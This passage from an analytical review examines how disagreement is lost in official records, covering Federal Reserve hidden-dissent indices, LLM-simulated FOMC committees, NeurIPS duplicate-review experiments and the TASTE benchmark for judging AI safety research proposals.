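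A deeper problem is that the network is trained to recognize disagreement from the same votes it is supposed to correct. Minehan objected but voted yes, so her record is labeled as agreement, and training on it pushes her score towards 0. If the network predicted every vote perfectly, no member who voted yes would have a high score, and hidden dissent would disappear from the index. The method works only because the network can't fit every label. Minehan's words resemble those of members who voted no, so she gets a higher score than her label implies. But an ordinary error can also give a yes vote a high score. If the network errs equally often on both kinds of vote, it would score about 520 of the 3,279 yes votes above 0.5, more than twice the number of actual dissents. The scores can't show which of those 520 are hidden objections.

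The scores also run high because of the balancing in step 5. Votes in favour outnumbered votes against by 13.4 to 1, and the network was trained as if the two were equally common. This is the same distortion as in an archive that publishes one side's wins more often, and the correction is the same:

true odds of a vote against = odds from the score ÷ 13.4

If the network is otherwise well calibrated, a score of 0.5 means a 7% chance of a vote against, and a score of 0.8 means a 23% chance. The chance exceeds 50% only when the score exceeds 0.93. The index can still rank members and meetings, but an average score of 0.4 for a meeting does not mean that 40% of the members privately disagreed.

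Some evidence suggests that the ranking is meaningful. Hidden dissent rises when inflation is higher and unemployment lower, whereas formal dissent shows no reliable link to either once the researchers allow for members' backgrounds. Hidden dissent also rises when participants' published projections differ more about the right path for interest rates, although that explains only about 12% of its variation. Tsang and Yang also point out that Jerry Jordan, a regional president, scored 0.82 at a 1992 meeting where he wanted easier policy and 0.80 in 1994 when he wanted tighter policy. This evidence is weaker because Jordan formally dissented both times, so his scores show only that the model recognises open dissent.

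The index doesn't show what a member wanted instead. The data included only 244 votes against, too few to train separate categories of dissent. A simple hawk–dove scale would not solve this, because 62 of the 503 dissents since 1936 were neither for tighter nor for easier policy. Charles Plosser's dissent in September 2014, for example, was about the wording of the statement.

### Forecasting growth from what the vote left out

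If hidden dissent is real, it might contain information about the economy that the decision doesn't. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, tested this with the version of Tsang and Yang's index that uses the minutes. They forecast US economic growth over the next four quarters, for 70 periods ending between late 2008 and early 2026. They started with a model that used 123 public economic and financial series, then added measures from the minutes one at a time.

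The model forecasts a range of outcomes at 19 levels, from a figure that growth should fall below only 5% of the time to one it should fall below 95% of the time. For a level τ, the loss is

- τ × the miss, if growth comes in above the forecast
- (1 − τ) × the miss, if growth comes in below it

Suppose the 25% level is at 1% growth. If growth turns out to be 3%, the loss is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. If it is −1%, the loss is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, which is larger because the forecast gave growth only a 25% chance of falling below 1%. The table shows how each measure changed the loss across all 19 levels and in the centre, from the 30% to the 70% level.

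| Measure added | All levels | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden dissent | −4.1% | −5.6% |
| Share of paragraphs giving different groups different views | −3.5% | −4.9% |
| The committee's stated balance of risks | −1.5% | −2.1% |
| Disagreement about risks, judged from words like "few" and "most" | +1.1% | +2.1% |
| Length of the minutes | +1.0% | +0.3% |

The gain from the stated balance of risks was too small to distinguish from zero, and neither the committee's published growth projections nor the share of dissenting votes improved the predictions. Most of the gain from counting paragraphs disappeared when the researchers adjusted the basic model to make better use of the public data. The gain from hidden dissent remained after that adjustment, and also when they added professional forecasters' predictions or the Federal Reserve staff's own forecast.

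Ortiz and Rodrigo specified their main tests in writing beforehand and reported one that failed. When they shrank the influence of hidden dissent as strongly as that of the 123 other series, the gain fell to 0.03%. They reply, correctly, that this much shrinkage would suppress almost any single measure, since it left less than a thousandth of the measure's usual weight in the centre. But the result still depends on shrinking hidden dissent less than the other series. The 70 four-quarter periods also overlap, so the researchers estimate that they amount to about twenty independent observations.

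Over the 41 periods with available transcripts, scores based on what the members said made the forecasts worse, while the index from the minutes reduced the loss by 3.8%, even though the minutes are a polished summary. Ortiz and Rodrigo conclude that the committee filters its discussion, and that the disagreement it chooses to write down is the informative part.

That is possible, since a committee secretary might leave out passing complaints and keep the objections that several people took seriously. But Tsang and Yang's model learned from transcripts, and a substitute measure that forecasts better than the original may be measuring something else. The three measures of disagreement in the minutes barely correlate with one another (0.31, −0.13 and 0.01). Tsang and Yang think the index mostly reflects different preferences about interest rates, while Ortiz and Rodrigo think it reflects different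 readings of the economy. Tsang and Yang also find that stock and bond prices react to hidden dissent in the minutes, but Ortiz and Rodrigo find that an unusually high reading moves the two-year Treasury yield by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

In the study, adding the committee's hidden dissent moved the centre of the forecasts. If that dissent were a sign of uncertainty, adding it should have widened their range instead. When hidden dissent was high, growth tended to exceed professional forecasts, by 0.5 points on average, and when it was low, growth fell short of them by 0.7 points. A forecaster who ignored the minutes would therefore have been wrong in a predictable direction, not simply overconfident. The spread of the participants' published growth projections did rise with uncertainty, but it did not improve the forecasts.

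None of this shows that minutes would help a model predict the committee's own decisions, and the result may not apply to other central banks. Ortiz and Rodrigo suggest that where members dissent freely, as at the Bank of England, the votes may already contain the information that the Federal Reserve's minutes add. They did not test this, and they leave open whether that information comes from the discussion itself or from what the members know. Simulated committees of AI agents might help to separate the two.

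### When members know the record is public

The obvious way to recover hidden dissent is to keep and publish fuller records. In 1993, according to *The Federal Reserve's Dual Mandate*, the committee decided to release transcripts of its current meetings and to produce edited ones going back to 1976. Researchers can therefore compare meetings where members expected publication with meetings where they didn't.

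Ellen Meade and David Stasavage studied the effect of publishing the transcripts in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), as did Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2017). Howes and colleagues, citing earlier work by Meade, end their data in 1990 because publication made dissent and controversial opinions less frequent. Ortiz and Rodrigo, using Tsang and Yang's scores, find that the disagreement members expressed fell by almost half in the transcripts once members knew the transcripts would be published, and by more in the minutes. They cite Hansen and his colleagues as also concluding that publicity changed how much the committee disagrees on the record.

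Publicity probably doesn't account for the whole drop. The scores tend to fall when inflation does, and inflation was much lower in the decade after 1993 than in the late 1970s. The minutes also changed form in 1993, according to Tsang and Yang, who used two older documents for earlier years. Some of the larger fall in the minutes may therefore come from the way officials wrote them. The transcripts don't have that problem, so their fall of almost half is the better evidence.

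It is harder to tell whether the lost disagreement was valuable. Hidden dissent was unrelated to later growth before 1993, when members spoke more freely, and positively related to it afterwards. Ortiz and Rodrigo could not establish that this difference was more than chance, so their results don't show whether candid meetings were more or less informative.

Members evidently still felt observed despite the five-year delay. A developer who trained a model on the complete transcripts from after 1993 would still miss some of the disagreement, because members no longer voiced it. Adding transcripts from before 1993 would also give the model a false picture of how much disagreement had changed, as would combining the Supreme Court's published votes from the 1920s and the 1990s.

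A written record made before the discussion might do less damage, and the Federal Reserve already collects something close to one. Four times a year, before the meeting, each participant submits projections for the economy and, since 2012, the interest rate they consider appropriate. The Fed publishes the answers without names. They cover all nineteen participants, none of whom has yet heard a colleague's argument or the chair's preference at that meeting. For a developer, the spread of these rates would be a better soft label than a 12–0 vote.

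Even anonymous answers may be cautious when the people giving them know that markets will react. Ortiz and Rodrigo cite earlier research suggesting that policymakers' published projections don't fully reflect what they think. The committee could test this by collecting a second set of answers, promising to keep them sealed for many years, and later comparing the two sets.

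## A simulated Federal Reserve committee set to the official dissent rate

The Federal Reserve's transcripts show how members disagreed in the past, but nobody can rerun a meeting with different members or a different chair. Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, built a simulated committee to run such experiments. Language models play the members, discuss the economy and vote. Kazinnik and Sinclair chose how readily the simulated members dissent so that the committee would reproduce the dissent rate in the official vote record.

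### How the simulated meeting works

Twelve copies of GPT-4o each play one voting member. All the agents receive the same economic figures and the committee's previous statement. Each also receives a persona describing the member's career, main concerns and views on interest rates. For current meetings, the program adds recent news, members' speeches and a summary of regional conditions modelled on the Beige Book, the Federal Reserve's regional survey.

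A meeting then runs as follows:

1. Each agent privately recommends an interest rate, gives its reasons and states its confidence.
2. The chair opens by naming the main difficulty, such as high inflation alongside a weak job market, without revealing a preferred rate.
3. In the first round, members describe the economy without naming a rate. Junior members speak first, so that senior ones sway them less.
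4. The chair sums up, and in the second round members state the rate they now favour.
5. The chair proposes one rate. Members signal support, discomfort or an intention to dissent, and the chair may revise the proposal.
6. The members vote. An agent votes against the proposal only if its disagreement exceeds a threshold, and the chair always votes in favour. If a majority dissents, the committee adopts the median of the members' preferred rates instead.

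The program treats each agent's belief about the right rate as a bell curve centred on its recommendation. It calculates the curve's standard deviation, or width, from the agent's stated confidence c:

width = 25 basis points × (1 − c) ÷ c

An agent with 50% confidence gets a curve with a width of 25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), while one with 85% confidence gets a width of 4.4. When an agent hears an argument, it moves towards the rate the argument implies, and it moves less if its curve is narrower. If the argument counts as evidence with a width of 25 basis points, the agent with 50% confidence moves halfway to that rate and the agent with 85% confidence moves only 3% of the way.

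In the runs for April 2026, the members' average confidence ranged only from 80.5% to 85%, so the simulation barely distinguishes torn members from sure ones. The curves are also very narrow. The agent playing Beth Hammack recommended 3.88% with 85% confidence, when the actual rate was about 3.63%. The formula turns that 85% into near certainty, because the resulting curve implies a chance of less than one in a million that the right rate was 3.63% or lower. If the 85% meant the chance that the right rate lay within an eighth of a point of the recommendation, the curve would be about twice as wide.

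### Forecasting the rate without a discussion

Kazinnik and Sinclair tested the simulation on all 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. Before each meeting, they reset the simulation to the real statement, list of members and previous rate. They also fed the agents' private recommendations into a voting formula, which skips the discussion. In the formula, the chair proposes the median recommendation and each member accepts it if it is close enough to their own.

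| Method | Average error, all meetings | Direction right, all meetings | Average error, 74 rate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 90.8% | 12.8 |
| Same opinions, voting formula | 7.5 | 93.1% | 13.6 |
| Always predicting no change | 12.6 | 66.1% | 37.0 |

In a further test, the researchers dropped the meeting and aggregated the opinions, which gave an error of 8.0 basis points, compared with 8.3 with discussion.

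These results are the best evidence against the worry that a model needs the deliberation missing from the records. The agents received no record of members' private discussions, and the forecast was as good without a simulated discussion as with one. GPT-4o's training text probably included some published minutes and transcripts, but a forecaster evidently doesn't need to supply them.

The result is weaker evidence about real discussions. Fédéric Holm-Hadulla, a European Central Bank economist, pointed out in his *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* (2026) that all the agents share the same information. Real members may know things their colleagues don't, such as what firms in their district are planning. Because the agents had the same data, they had little new information to exchange, so their discussion could hardly have improved the forecast.

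In a sample of 60 meetings, removing either the first round or the chair's opening raised dissent by roughly 40%. Kazinnik and Sinclair describe this as the effect of removing discussion, although they removed only one part at a time. At the official dissent rate, a 40% rise adds between 0.2 and 0.4 dissenting votes per meeting. The paper gives no margin of error.

### Did the model remember the answers?

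GPT-4o could have memorized most of these decisions during training. When the researchers asked it for the decisions without giving it economic data, it got 212 right, or 97.2%. Its training data end in October 2023. The Federal Reserve cut rates at six of the 22 later meetings and left them unchanged at the other 16. A model that had memorized every earlier decision and answered "no change" for every later one would also score 212, so GPT-4o may have memorized all the earlier decisions.

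Kazinnik and Sinclair argue that the simulation doesn't rely on this memory. Its average error was 8.2 basis points before the cutoff and 9.1 after it, a difference well within chance. But the later meetings were easier to predict. A forecast of no change at every meeting would have missed by an average of about 13.1 basis points before the cutoff and only 8.0 after it. The simulation therefore clearly beat this forecast on meetings it could have remembered and did slightly worse on those it couldn't. From September 2023 onwards, it got the direction right at 18 of 23 meetings, compared with 17 for the no-change forecast.

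Twenty-two meetings are too few to prove that memory helped. Average error also favours the simple forecast because it is exactly right whenever the committee leaves the rate unchanged, while the simulation can output a figure such as 3.58%. Memory can't explain why the voting formula did as well as the discussion, since both started from the same opinions, but it could have made both look more accurate than they would be on new meetings.

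The pattern of errors is better evidence for Kazinnik and Sinclair. Nine of the ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcome GPT-4o could recall, including the emergency cut of March 2020. If the simulation had relied on recall, it should have predicted these famous meetings accurately. The table shows four of the largest errors, with changes in basis points.

| Meeting | Actual change | Simulated change |
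|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | −100 | −34.5 |
| September 2022 | +75 | +22.5 |
| September 2024 | −50 | −4.5 |
| October 2008 | −50 | −100 |

The simulation missed by more than 25 basis points at twelve meetings. It understated an unusually large move at eight of them and overstated a move at only one, in October 2008. The committee left the rate unchanged at the other three. The paper describes the simulated rises of 2022 as half-point steps, but the four that appear in its list of large errors were rises of 23 to 38 basis points.

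Forecasts made in advance avoid the memory problem. In April 2026 Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded predictions for the rest of the year's meetings, using a version of the program that they later corrected. The Federal Reserve held the rate in April, June and July. *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates* (Mueller, 2026) reports a quarter-point rise in September, and *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the rate stayed at 3.75–4% in October. Over these five meetings the predictions were off by 11 basis points on average, compared with 10 for a forecast that the rate would stay at its April level. The researchers plan to record newer forecasts a few days before each meeting, which will make a fairer test.

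### One dissent rate, many possible committees

Kazinnik and Sinclair set the threshold for dissent so that a typical simulated committee matches the historical rate of 4–8% of votes. That rate leaves out members who disagreed but voted with the majority, so the simulated votes understate disagreement just as the official record does.

Matching the official dissent rate doesn't determine how far apart the members' preferred interest rates are. The table shows two committees in which those preferences follow a bell curve around the chair's proposal and 6% of members vote against it.

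| Spread of preferred rates (standard deviation) | Distance needed for a vote against | Votes against | Members more than 15 basis points from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 basis points | 19 basis points | 6% | 13% |
| 30 basis points | 56 basis points | 6% | 62% |

Members of the first committee mostly agree but dissent fairly readily when they don't, while members of the second disagree widely but seldom dissent. A researcher who adjusts the threshold until 6% dissent can reproduce either committee's votes, and needs some record of the members' actual preferences to know which one resembles the real committee.

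In the simulation, the spread in preferred rates comes mainly from the personas. Kazinnik and Sinclair compared this spread with preferences other researchers had reconstructed for the 1970s committee. Preferred rates covered a range of 45 basis points at one simulated meeting, and 13, 31 and 100 at three historical ones. The comparison is a useful check because it doesn't use votes, but almost any plausible result would fall between 13 and 100. The simulated meeting was also set in an invented economic crisis, with former members replacing four of the current ones.

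### What the threshold changes

The threshold has little effect on the accuracy of the rate forecast. The chair's proposal passed at 98% of the simulated meetings, and the average error stayed between 8.17 and 8.67 basis points when other voting rules replaced majority rule. The threshold should also matter little for the paper's largest effect. Replacing four of the twelve members with former hawks, rather than former doves, raised the simulated rate by 168 basis points over four meetings. That gap reflects the agents' policy preferences, so its accuracy depends mostly on the personas.

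The threshold and the voting procedure matter a great deal for studying disagreement. The paper gives two conflicting accounts of dissent in the same 2026 scenario, in which Jerome Powell remains chair and oil prices ease. The text reports 51 dissents in 30 simulated meetings, or 1.7 per meeting, mostly from members who wanted a cut. A table reports 22 dissents in 60 meetings, or 0.37 per meeting, mostly from members who wanted a higher rate. The table probably comes from an earlier version of the program. If so, changing the program multiplied the dissent rate by almost five and reversed the direction of most dissents.

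The real committee produced nine dissents at its five meetings from April to October 2026, or 1.8 per meeting. This is close to the 1.7 in the text, but the simulation was wrong about who dissented and why. In the simulation, Neel Kashkari and Christopher Waller dissented most often, and they wanted cuts. Waller cast none of the nine real dissents, Kashkari's two were against easier policy, and only Miran's was for a cut.

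The scenario assumed that inflation would ease, but it rose instead, which explains part of the mismatch. It explains less of the mismatch in April, when the agents' data was only weeks old. Most of the real dissents that month were also about wording, and the simulated members vote only on a rate. Holm-Hadulla raised this limitation in March, noting that central banks decide on communication as well as rates.

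The threshold matters most in the paper's experiment on political pressure. A president demanded a rate of 2.625%, about a percentage point below the current one, and the chair proposed a rate partway towards it. When the proposal moved a quarter of the way, to roughly 30 basis points below what the committee would otherwise have chosen, at least eight of the eleven other members voted against it. The proposal failed, and the final rate barely changed. Kazinnik and Sinclair conclude that the committee's rules can block a chair who has given in to a president.

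Real members have put up with much larger differences. Estimates by Howes and colleagues suggest that most members who were a full point away from the rest of the committee still voted for the decision. But those members were outnumbered, and a majority that disagrees with its chair might be bolder. We can't tell from the official dissent rate, because it comes almost entirely from meetings where most members accepted the proposal. The simulated revolt therefore depends on extrapolating from ordinary meetings to unusual ones.

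In conference slides from March 2026 with the same title, Kazinnik and Sinclair acknowledge that they calibrated the penalty for dissenting instead of estimating it from members' behaviour. The slides also show that the voting assumptions alone can produce a large rise in dissent. Under political pressure, dissent rose from almost nothing to 88% in the simulation with discussion, and to 61% in the voting formula, which has no discussion.

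Another of the paper's findings depends less on the threshold. When the program told every member about the president's demand for a cut, the members' own preferences shifted, which lowered the final rate by about 10 basis points. A demand for a rise raised their preferred rates by about as much. But language models may drift towards any number in their instructions, so this finding also needs to be compared with how people respond.

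### A run set to hidden dissent

Researchers could test how much the official dissent rate matters by giving the simulation two thresholds, one for objecting in the discussion and one for voting against the proposal. They could set the first to match the share of members who argued for a different interest rate in the transcripts, and the second to match the votes at the same meetings. Tsang and Yang's hidden dissent scores would be harder to use as a target because the scores overstate how many members disagreed.

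The interest rate forecasts would probably stay about the same. It would be more informative to repeat the pressure experiment with agents that often object but still vote yes. If the chair's altered proposal still failed, the conclusion about the committee's rules would be much stronger. If it passed, the original result would have come from treating the absence of a dissenting vote as agreement. Researchers would also need to compare each agent's preferred interest rate with the real member's, since a simulation can produce the right number of dissents from the wrong members.

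### Three other simulated committees

Earlier simulations use different records, and none of them tests whether the agents disagree as the real members did in private.

| Simulation | Main records the agents receive | Meetings | Treatment of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOMC In Silico | Economic data, last statement, biographies | 218 | Total set to match official votes |
| MiniFed | Beige Book, confidential staff analysis, some transcripts | 8 | Each agent scored against the real member's vote |
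| FedSight AI | Beige Book, members' rate projections, market odds | 16 | Each agent scored against the committee's decision |
| Takano and colleagues' debate model | Beige Book, inflation, unemployment, past rates | 60 | Not scored |

The best version of *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) predicted 15 of 16 decisions from 2023 and 2024. Market odds may explain much of that accuracy, and the paper doesn't report how well those odds did alone. The agents also saw the anonymous rate projections, which do record disagreement. But the scoring counts every vote against the committee's decision as an error, so an agent that correctly reproduced a real dissent would be marked wrong.

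In *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025), seven agents with assigned leanings debated whether the committee would raise, hold or lower the rate. The researchers chose 60 hard meetings, mostly turning points. Debate raised the F1 score from 0.415 to 0.476, whereas discussion didn't help in *FOMC In Silico*. Average recall, the mean share of each kind of decision that the model predicted correctly, rose by the equivalent of two more correct rate changes or four more correct holds, which could easily be chance. Debate also led more agents to agree on holding, with votes to hold rising from 234 to 296 out of 420, although the researchers conclude that debate reduced the bias towards holding.

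*MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to using a record of deliberation. It based its personas partly on transcripts of earlier meetings and simulated five voting members at the eight meetings of 2018. The simulation got six of the eight decisions right. Agents that voted at more than one meeting matched the real member's vote between 37.5% and 87.5% of the time.

The five real members had voted together at every meeting, so any disagreement among the agents counted as a mistake. Seok and colleagues describe this unanimity as hard to reproduce. Some of the mismatched votes may have been realistic, since a member could have argued for that option before voting with the majority. Researchers could check this in the 2018 transcripts, which are now public.

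## Accept and reject decisions in scientific peer review

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two committees that worked independently. The results show how often a second committee would have decided differently, and therefore how much confidence a model trained on these decisions should place in any one of them.

### Two committees for each paper

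At NeurIPS, at least three reviewers usually score a paper from 1 to 10 and explain their scores. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper, and an area chair, who oversees a group of papers, recommends accepting or rejecting it.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) look back at the first experiment, which they ran as the conference's program chairs. They picked the papers at random and randomly split the reviewers into two groups. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the larger repeat, in which the reviewers and area chairs didn't know that a second committee was judging the same paper.

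| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

Committees that picked papers at random at the 2021 acceptance rate would have disagreed on 35% of them, so the real committees did only a little better than chance. The 580 include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those, the 2021 disagreement rate would be 27%.

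Authors knew about the experiment, and some put more effort into defending the copy with the better reviews. For 50 papers, they replied only to that copy's reviews. This could have created artificial disagreement, but the conference accepted only two of the 50, so this effect can't explain many of the 203 cases.

Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed the area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions had differed. In 48% of replies, they called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. On 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions, so soft labels built from either committee's votes would have shown complete certainty.

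### What an accept label is worth

If all we know about a paper is that a 2021 committee accepted it, the chance that a second committee would also accept it is 49%. If the first committee rejected it, the chance is 15%. Hard labels code these decisions as 1 and 0.

Training a model on 0.49 and 0.15 instead of hard accept and reject labels would count the uncertainty twice. If 95% of committees would accept papers of a certain kind, a model trained on hard labels can learn 0.95, but a model trained on the softened labels would learn 0.47. The 49% is an average over strong and borderline papers, and is useful to a reader who knows only the label.

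Labels for the best papers are even less reliable. Beygelzimer and colleagues worked out how the 2021 results would have changed with stricter or looser standards. Area chairs had marked some papers that the conference could move up or down a category, and the conference chose a few accepted papers for talks or special mention.

| Papers counted as accepted | Share of all papers | Left out by the other committee | Left out if chosen by lottery |
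|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and special mentions only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| Acceptances not marked "down" | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Actual acceptances | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Acceptances and rejections marked "up" | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

One committee chose 29 papers for the top group and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A developer who wanted clean examples of excellent research might train only on papers chosen for the top group, but those labels are the least repeatable in the archive.

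### What the conference publishes

After the 2021 conference, NeurIPS released the reviews of accepted papers, along with the authors' replies and their discussion with the committee. It kept the reviews of rejected papers private unless the authors chose to release them. A developer who used only the public reviews would have few examples of rejections, though three quarters of submissions were rejected. This is archival selection by outcome, as when a Chinese court publishes more of one side's wins. It is hard to correct because authors probably differ in how willing they are to publish a harsh review.

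The area chairs' doubts were also private. They marked on a form whether they were certain, would accept a different category or wanted to discuss the paper further, and were told that authors and reviewers would not see the answer. Based on the table above, they marked about 30% of acceptances as ones they could give up. If a doubtful acceptance by one committee counts as consistent with a rejection by the other, and a doubtful rejection as consistent with an acceptance, the rate of disagreement falls from 23% to 16%, so the private answers flagged nearly a third of the disagreements. Releasing these answers would be an easy way to warn developers about uncertain labels, although area chairs might express less doubt if they expected authors to read them.

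Even the written explanation can hide a change of mind. When senior area chairs moved a paper to another category to keep standards consistent, they often asked the area chair to edit the summary of the reviews to match. In nine cases the area chair seems to have changed "accept" to "reject" without updating the private answer, so the rejected paper was still marked as one the conference could move down. A model that learns from the final summaries would be trained on an argument for rejection from someone who had first recommended acceptance.

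### Estimating disagreement from scores

Few conferences will run a second committee, but reviewers' scores might provide a substitute. After allowing for generous and harsh scorers, Cortes and Lawrence split the variation in the 2014 scores into a part shared by a paper's reviewers and a part specific to each reviewer. The two parts were almost equal, at 1.28 and 1.27. The researchers then simulated committees of three reviewers and estimated that a second committee would accept about 63% of the papers the first accepted, but the real figure was about 50%.

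Cortes and Lawrence point out that the 2014 experiment was small enough for chance to explain the gap. But the larger 2021 experiment gave 49%, so the simulation was probably too optimistic. It treats each reviewer's personal opinion as independent, so averaging three reviewers should cut that part of the variation to a third:

expected correlation between committees' average scores = 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75

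The measured correlation between the two committees' average scores, each taken over three reviewers, was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence compare this with a prediction of 0.50, but that prediction is for the scores of two single reviewers. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.55 and an acceptance rate of 23% imply that each committee would accept 49% of the papers the other accepted, almost exactly what both experiments found.

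Reviewers of the same copy therefore agreed with one another more than with the other committee. Discussion may be one reason, since reviewers who talk can come to share a view that outsiders don't. It can't be the only reason, because in 2021 the two committees' initial scores, given before the discussion, had a correlation of just 0.575. The correlation rose only to 0.586 after the authors' replies and the discussion.

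*The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the same kind of noise from the 2017 to 2025 records of ICLR, another machine-learning conference, which publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. With three reviewers per committee, the simulated rate of disagreement matches the 23.0% that NeurIPS measured in 2021. This is a limited test because it rests on one matching number from a different conference, but it suggests that a conference with open scores can estimate how inconsistent its decisions are without reviewing any paper twice.

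### The ceiling on accuracy

The experiments also limit how well any model can predict decisions from the papers alone. Suppose a paper has a probability p of acceptance by a randomly chosen committee. Then

chance that two committees disagree = 2 × p × (1 − p)

accuracy of the best possible guess = the larger of p and 1 − p

The 2021 disagreement rate of 23% is an average over papers, and the highest accuracy a predictor could reach depends on how the uncertainty is spread among those papers. If 46% of papers were coin tosses and the rest were certain rejections, a perfect predictor would be right 77% of the time. If every paper clearly leaned towards acceptance or rejection, and committees went against that lean 13% of the time, the predictor would be right 87% of the time. If the papers' quality and the committees' errors both followed bell curves, it would be right about 84% of the time.

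Always answering "reject" would have been right 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the second committee, which matched the first on 77.0% of papers. Plain accuracy is a poor score here because it ranks a committee of experts below a rule that rejects every paper. It also leaves little room to measure a model's skill. A reported accuracy of 95% from the text of the papers is reason to suspect that the text reveals the decision, for instance because researchers had already revised the accepted papers in response to the reviews.

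*The Review Lottery* includes a simple statistical model of ICLR decisions with an AUC of 0.933, the probability that it rates a random accepted paper above a random rejected one. Its predicted acceptance rates also stay close to the observed ones, so it is well calibrated. Under the bell-curve assumption, a perfect judge of NeurIPS papers would reach an AUC of only about 0.87. The ICLR model can probably exceed this because it uses the scores of the committee whose decision it predicts. It has learned how a conference turns scores into decisions, which is much easier than judging research.

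### Citations in place of decisions

Some developers use citations instead of committee decisions as a signal of quality. *Today's Overview* (2026), a digest of AI research, describes a "Scientific Judge" that was trained on citations to predict which of two papers would have more impact. It beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro at this task, including on papers from later years and from fields it had not trained on. Its developers then used its verdicts as rewards to train a second model to propose research ideas.

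Citations come from a much larger group than three reviewers, but they measure something else. Among 414 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between review scores and later citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the rejected papers that they traced to other venues, higher scores were associated with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at spotting strong ones. Part of the difference may arise because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which leaves less variation to correlate with citations.

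According to the digest, a model trained on citations will favour fashionable fields. In one respect this error is worse than the noise in a committee's decisions, because more citation data won't average it out. The second model could learn to propose popular topics whether or not they are good.

### How TASTE turns disagreement into labels

The *TASTE* benchmark (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge AI safety research before anyone has done it. For each of 92 pairs of research proposals, a model predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

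The labels went through several stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions, three per question.
2. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience rated them. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence.
3. The four split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within the pair and revised their scores.
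4. The benchmark kept a comparison only if one researcher had strong confidence in both scores after the discussion and the scores differed by at least two points. That researcher's preference became the label.
5. To stop a few proposals from dominating, the developers limited each to ten comparisons, which cut the total from 166 to 92.

Before discussion, researchers agreed with the members of the other pair on only 53% of comparisons, about what guessing would give. After discussion, agreement was 68% for judgments made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues credit the combination of discussion and filtering by confidence. The filter seems essential, because agreement after discussion was 49% across all confidence levels, no better than before. This lack of overall improvement resembles the NeurIPS committees' failure to converge.

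The finished label is a hard label that names one winner and leaves out the size of the gap, the other researchers' scores and the earlier opinion of the person who set it. Most of the contested comparisons are gone, but in 16 of the 92 pairs, the researchers in the other discussion pair mostly preferred the proposal that the label marks as worse. A model whose answer matches theirs loses a point. Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels. Unlike NeurIPS, the developers kept the missing information. They offer the full set of scores, confidence ratings and comments to safety researchers, who could use it to build soft labels.

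### Is 60% better than guessing?

A model fitted to the labeller's personal habits could exceed 77%, because that figure measures how often scores drawn from other researchers agree with the label. The figure is also imprecise. Other ways of choosing which comparisons to drop would have given anything from 70% to 82%, and on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals it was 83%.

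The 60% is even less certain. A model guessing at random would get at least 55 of the 92 pairs right (60%) about 4% of the time. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% about half the time. The models averaged 52%. Four proposals each appear in ten pairs. On the 52 pairs without them, Fable 5 scored 62% and researchers about 70%.

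Some results suggest that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed to reason for longer, and it reached 69% on pairs of proposals from different research questions when it could see those questions. It scored only 31% on pairs that answered the same question. Researchers were told not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question, but models often based their choice on that. Hiding the question raised five models' accuracy on these same-question pairs by 17 points on average, though there were only 18 such pairs.

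Models released after Fable 5 did no better. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 51% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. A score below 50% could be due to chance, given so few pairs, or to a consistent preference that the researchers didn't share, such as favoring the more direct answer to the question.

Some models improved when shown examples of the researchers' past ratings. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, went from 59% to 66%. But the models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as noting that a certain researcher usually gives a 3 and dislikes artificial data. These shortcuts are a reasonable way to predict one person's labels, and they raise scores on a benchmark that takes most of its labels from two people. They would be little help in judging proposals for anyone else.

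A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. The objection is good, because 9% of the researchers' disagreements arose when someone didn't know of earlier work, which a search might have turned up.

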